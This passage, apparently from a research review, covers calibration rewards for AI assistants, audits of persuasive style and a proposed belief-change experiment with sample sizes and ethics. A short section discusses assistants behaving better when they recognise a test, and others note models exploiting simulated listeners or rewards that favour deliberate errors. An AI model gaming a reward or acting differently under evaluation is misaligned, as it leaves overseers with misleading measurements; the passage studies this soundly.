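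Scoring every sentence is a more direct solution. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 extension in which the model gives each sentence a confidence score and earns a logarithmic reward that depends on whether the sentence is judged factually correct. But this method puts calibration ahead of accuracy, which can reward deliberate errors.

Opinions are a harder problem because every reward described here depends on known correct answers. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a well-defined set of them. There is no such set for whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A developer could score the factual claims in an answer, such as what happened to traffic or trade in cities with a ban, but not the recommendation. It is also untested whether a model that learns from trivia to sound authoritative when it is right would use the same tone for recommendations.

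### Hedging everything

An assistant that states the same confidence for every answer can have a calibration error of zero, but it scores lower under a proper scoring rule than one that states each answer's actual chance of being right. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Under the Brier-based reward, stating 60% every time earns an average of 0.36, while stating 90% or 30% as appropriate earns 0.45.

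The ranking in LACIE also discourages blanket hedging, because right answers should be accepted. It does so less strongly, because it treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, so a model in doubt should lean towards hedging. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every use. Someone choosing a film can tolerate more wrong answers than someone choosing a drug dose.

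The simulated listener also overestimated how many right answers people would reject once training made the model more cautious. Its acceptance of right answers fell from 76% to 55%, while human participants' acceptance fell by only three percentage points. The difference was favourable in this case, but it shows that developers can't assume a simulated listener will react as people do. Training can also exploit such differences, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well with the simulated listener. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.

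### Preferences, repetition and length

Calibration training has to coexist with preference training, in which raters tend to mark hedged answers down. A small preference for confidence is enough to distort the stated number. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of b × q to the Brier-based reward because users like assistants that sound sure. The reward is then highest at

q = p + b/2

With a bonus of 0.2, the model should state 70% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, and it should add the same 10 points at every level, up to 100%. The ranking of its answers by confidence stays mostly intact, so discrimination barely suffers, but the confidence users see is consistently too high. A developer who trains for calibration first and for preferences afterwards could undo the benefit in the same way, but none of these experiments tested that sequence.

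Neither reward penalises repetition or empty length, either. The reward used by Damani and colleagues depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so it is the same for a ten-word answer and a 500-word one. In Band and colleagues' method, a paragraph that states a claim with 60% confidence twice gets the same reward as one that states it once, as long as the simulated reader's forecast doesn't change.

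LACIE may even encourage longer answers. After training, the model added details more often, mainly to right answers. Those details could be useful evidence, but the researchers had noticed that models also invent details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. The listener judged how convincing a response sounded without checking such details. If the listener trusts longer explanations more, as people do, it would reward padding in right answers.

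In principle, the belief target discourages padding better than a small penalty on every word, which would also penalise useful reasons. If a needless summary raises a reader's confidence from 60% to 65% in a claim that has a 60% chance of being true, the reader's forecast gets worse and the reward falls. This works only if the reader in the training loop responds to repetition as people do, which developers would first have to check.

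## Auditing an assistant for belief change caused by style

To audit an assistant's style, researchers need to know how often it repeats claims, writes smoothly or sounds confident, and how much this changes what users believe. Audits from 2026 count persuasive techniques in answers, track how users reply, and test whether models can spot repetition, but they don't measure users' beliefs.

### Counting persuasive techniques

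Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where users make everyday requests for information and advice. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into one-sentence questions. A model played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and five models played the assistant. Each combination ran once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

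Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the answers using a list of 40 techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 assistant turns, compared with 63.4% of 372 Reddit comments on the same posts.

The definition of a technique is very broad and includes logical appeal and citing evidence. Logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the assistants' turns and 22.6% of the comments. Reasons and evidence are content rather than style, so an assistant that explained its answers well would look highly persuasive by this measure. Framing, which appeared in 34.3% of turns, is closer to style.

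Length could also explain part of the gap, because a longer text has more chances to contain a technique. If 63.4% of comment-length passages contained one and passages were independent, a reply eight times as long would contain at least one 99.97% of the time.

The labels are also less reliable for some techniques than for others. Two people labelled 53 AI answers, and on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.85 when the researchers pooled all their decisions but 0.60 when every technique counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled some of its own answers, because it was also one of the audited models.

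The audit is more useful for comparing instructions. When told to persuade, the models used framing 18.4 percentage points more often and encouraged reflection 17.6 points less often. Experiments in which a model is told to persuade may therefore be a poor guide to its everyday answers. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades, and their simulated users had no beliefs to measure.

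### How users question answers

Real conversations show whether users question what they read. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 assistant answers from two public collections, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these cases.

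The table shows how the odds that a user checked or challenged an answer, rather than accepting it, differed when the answer had a given feature. A value of 1 means no difference. The estimates account for topic, answer length, the model and the stage of the conversation.

| Feature of the answer | Checking (95% interval) | Challenging (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
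| Confident phrases | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
| References to research, experts or other authorities | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10) |
| Refusals | 1.83 (1.59 to 2.10) | 2.09 (1.82 to 2.39) |

The links with hedges and confident phrases are small. If users checked 12% of unhedged answers and challenged 17% of them, these figures imply that they would check about 13% of hedged answers and still challenge about 17%. The links may also not be causal, because assistants may hedge more on questions that users already doubt.

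Assistants often mentioned an authority without giving a source. Text patterns flagged references to authority in 31.9% of answers, but only about two thirds of the flags were correct, which lowers the estimate to about 21%. Web addresses appeared in 1.33% of answers, though the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen. An auditor should still count references to authority separately from sources that a user can open, because otherwise an assistant could improve its score just by mentioning experts more often.

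A user who carries on without comment may believe the answer, doubt it silently or have checked it elsewhere. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that looking up more information online was among the most common ways to check an answer. Saved conversations don't record these searches.

### Asking models to find repetition

An auditor counting repetition in thousands of answers would probably use a model. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested how well models find triggers, which are passages likely to bias a reader. Trained annotators marked 50 news articles for nine kinds of trigger, including repeated claims, appeals to authority and one-sided negativity. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then tried to identify which kinds each article contained and where they were.

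Fettach and De Bie scored the models with the formula

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where 1 is a perfect score. With ten example articles to learn from, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for naming the triggers in an article, close to the 0.75 that the two annotators reached when compared with each other. But the best model scored only 0.22 for locating the triggers, while the annotators scored 0.50.

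The models scored an average of 0.89 at detecting whether an article contained repetition. But 45 of the 50 articles did, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.95, with 45 hits, 5 false alarms and no misses. When the models had to locate the repeated claims, their average score was 0.30.

The models also relied on surface signs. On average, they marked appeals to authority in 30 articles, while the annotators marked them in 19. The annotators counted an authority only when it replaced evidence, so citing a public health agency as the source of a fact did not qualify. All six models marked one such sentence anyway.

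The benchmark tests whether models can find repetition. The annotators judged which passages would be likely to bias a typical reader, but no readers took part, so the results don't show whether repetition changes beliefs.

### An existing experiment to build on

Warren and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of style. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. About 4,100 also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

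The average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. It was also 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. A randomly assigned sign of confidence therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did.

The effect of confidence did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, but with this sample the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 points. Some of the signs of confidence also changed the content of the answer. For instance, "Plant experts agree" adds a claim about experts. Participants did not rate their belief before reading the answer or a week later, and the experiment did not vary repetition or readability.

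### An audit that measures belief

A fuller audit would combine an experiment on readers with a record of how the assistant usually writes. For the experiment, auditors would need a large set of claims, half true and half false, that most people find neither obvious nor absurd. They would list the reasons and evidence for each claim and write every version of the answer from that list.

| Feature | Versions | Main difficulty |
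|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Claim stated once, or three times | Repetition adds length, so the other version needs neutral filler |
| Readability | Dense prose, or plain prose | Simplifying a sentence can remove a qualification |
| Confidence | Hedged, plain or emphatic | A hedge or an emphatic phrase can bring in a new reason |

Combining these features gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of each answer. Confidence needs three levels because, in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain answers changed beliefs more than hedged or emphatic ones did.

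Participants would rate each claim from 0 to 100 before reading the answer, straight after and a week later. But judging a claim at the start can nearly remove the later effect of repetition, so an audit that collected initial ratings from everyone could miss that effect.

Randomly assigned groups have similar beliefs on average before they read anything, so auditors can measure the effect of style without asking for a rating beforehand. Half the participants could skip that rating, and auditors could compare the effect of style with and without it. Some participants should also give their first rating only a week after reading, in case an earlier rating would influence a later one.

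The main outcome is whether a feature of style raises belief in false claims as much as in true ones:

effect of a feature = average belief with the feature − average belief without it

The auditors would calculate the effect of style on belief separately for true and false claims. If plain prose raises belief in true claims by 3 points and lowers belief in false ones by 3, readers are probably using the clearer text to judge the reasons, and the assistant should keep writing plainly. If plain prose raises belief in both by 3 points, it makes the assistant more convincing without helping readers tell when the assistant is right.

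### Comparing the effect with the assistant's record

A real assistant's hedges may indicate how likely its answers are to be correct, unlike the hedges that auditors place in the experiment. Auditors would therefore also ask the assistant questions with known answers and record how often it hedges when right and when wrong.

Suppose readers think an answer has a 75% chance of being right before they consider its tone. Suppose also that they end up 5.8 points more confident after a plain answer than after a hedged one, which is the difference Wu and colleagues found. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how large a difference would be justified for each of three assistants.

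| Share of right answers hedged | Share of wrong answers hedged | Justified difference | A difference of 5.8 points is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 24 points | far too small |
| 25% | 30% | 5 points | about right |
| 20% | 20% | 0 points | too large |

The same reaction to a hedge can therefore be too weak for one assistant and too strong for another. An auditor can tell which assistant has a problem only by measuring both the assistants and how readers respond to their hedges.

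Auditors can treat repetition and readability in the same way, by recording how often each occurs in right and wrong answers.

### How many people the audit needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, at the usual 5% threshold for significance. For a comparison of two groups, the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

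where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a difference of 3 points and a standard deviation of 25, this gives about 1,090 people per group. These are realistic values. On a 100-point scale, the effect of confidence that Warren and colleagues found would be 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 23.

With three levels of confidence, the audit would need 3 × 1,090 = 3,270 people. It can also use the same people to test repetition and readability, because half of them would see each version of each feature. Testing one feature at a time, with a shared comparison group, would require five groups, or 5,450 people.

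Smaller effects require far more people, because halving the difference quadruples the sample.

| What the audit should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A 3-point effect | 1,090 |
| A 2.4-point effect, the gap between plain and emphatic answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment | 1,700 |
| A 1.2-point effect, which is what would remain of 3 points after a week if it faded like the repetition effect in Henderson and colleagues' experiment | 6,800 |
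| A 3-point difference between the effects on true and false claims, with one claim per person | 2,180 |
| The same difference, with one true and one false claim per person | 1,090 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each person's ratings of the true claim and the false one. A weaker correlation would require more people, so auditors should estimate it in a pilot. They should also allow for dropouts. If 30% of participants don't return after a week, a group must start with about 1,560 people to end with 1,090.

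The number of claims matters as well as the number of people. Suppose the effect of emphasis varies between claims with a standard deviation of 4 points. With eight true and eight false claims, the difference between the effects on true and false claims would have a standard error of 2 points from this variation alone, and recruiting more people would not reduce it. With 100 claims of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. Each participant could still see only a few of the claims.

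### Checking that the content is equal

The audit depends on the versions having the same content. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, instructing a model to sound more or less sure also changed the reasons in its answers, so such an instruction alone doesn't guarantee this. Two people who don't know the purpose of the audit could list the claims and reasons in each version, and the auditors could discard any version that adds or drops one.

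Readers may still understand evidence in plain prose that they would miss in dense prose, and their belief may rise because of that evidence. A few comprehension questions would show how much this matters. Auditors should also ask readers how confident each version sounds and how easy it is to read, to check that emphatic wording doesn't also make the text harder to read.

A model could do some of this checking more cheaply, but Fettach and De Bie's results suggest caution. A model that labels any mention of an expert as an appeal to authority might also label "studies clearly show" as new evidence, or miss that a qualification has been dropped. People should check at least a random sample of the model's decisions.

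Replacing the readers with models is riskier still. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' simulated listener, for example, reacted to added caution much more strongly than people did. Simulated readers could help auditors choose which versions to test, as long as people provide the final measurement.

### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant that recognises a test might hedge more carefully than it does with ordinary users. This could distort the record of the assistant's habits, but it can't affect the experiment on readers, because the auditors have fixed the texts in advance.

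OpenAI instructs its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The instruction concerns actions, and models may not follow it.

Auditors can check whether an assistant behaves differently under test by comparing its test answers with its answers to similar questions in real conversations that users have agreed to share. If it hedges 30% of its test answers but only 15% of its everyday ones, the test probably makes it look better than it is. Test questions worded like those of real users would also be harder for the assistant to recognise as a test than trivia from a well-known benchmark.

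### Ethics and debriefing

The experiment deliberately makes false claims more convincing, and some participants may believe them for a week. Auditors can limit the harm by avoiding claims that people might act on, such as drug doses. The results may then not apply to high-stakes claims, because people may respond differently to confident wording when the stakes are high. Warren and colleagues found that participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or physics answers.

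Before participants consent, auditors should tell them that some of the answers will be false. This need not spoil the results for repetition, since general warnings did not reliably change its effect in earlier research. But such warnings may reduce the effect of expressed confidence, which auditors could test by varying how specific the warning is.

At the end, auditors should give every participant the correct answer to each question. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the type of confidence or source indicator no longer affected trust in the chatbot once participants knew whether it had been right. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale when the chatbot's answer was wrong. These results are encouraging, but the researchers asked immediately, and only about trust in the chatbot, not belief in the claim. Auditors should ask some participants to rate the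 claims again a few days after the correction, and send the correct answers to anyone who drops out before the final session.

### What developers and regulators ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, honesty, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

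Both values apply to style. An assistant that sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers is not conveying its uncertainty, and one that persuades by repetition does not improve the user's understanding. An auditor can tell from these values what to look for, but as stated they don't specify how closely wording should match accuracy, or how far wording alone may move a belief.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also drops most of the earlier rules on style. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted "style guidance" included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which concern character more than wording.

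In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) separately committed not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves these principles unchanged. They would cover a propaganda campaign, but it is less clear that they cover an unnecessary summary that makes an honest mistake slightly more believable.

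Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. An auditor would find it even harder to set a pass mark from a description of good character than from rules. Regulators who enforce rules on manipulative techniques, such as the European Union's, also need a way to decide how much influence is too much.

The audit could supply a measurable standard. For example, a developer could promise that its assistant's usual style raises belief in false claims by less than 3 points, compared with the same content stated once, in plain prose and with a suitable hedge. The assistant would pass if the upper end of the 95% interval for the effect were below 3 points. With 1,090 people per group, an assistant whose style had no effect would pass 80% of the time, and one with a true effect of 1 point would pass 46% of the time. The second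 assistant's developer would therefore have a reason to pay for a larger audit or change the style.

The limit of 3 points is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and no sample size can settle it. A stricter limit would make sense for medical questions than for trivia, but lowering it to 1 point would require about 9,800 people per group to keep the same chance of passing an assistant whose style has no effect.
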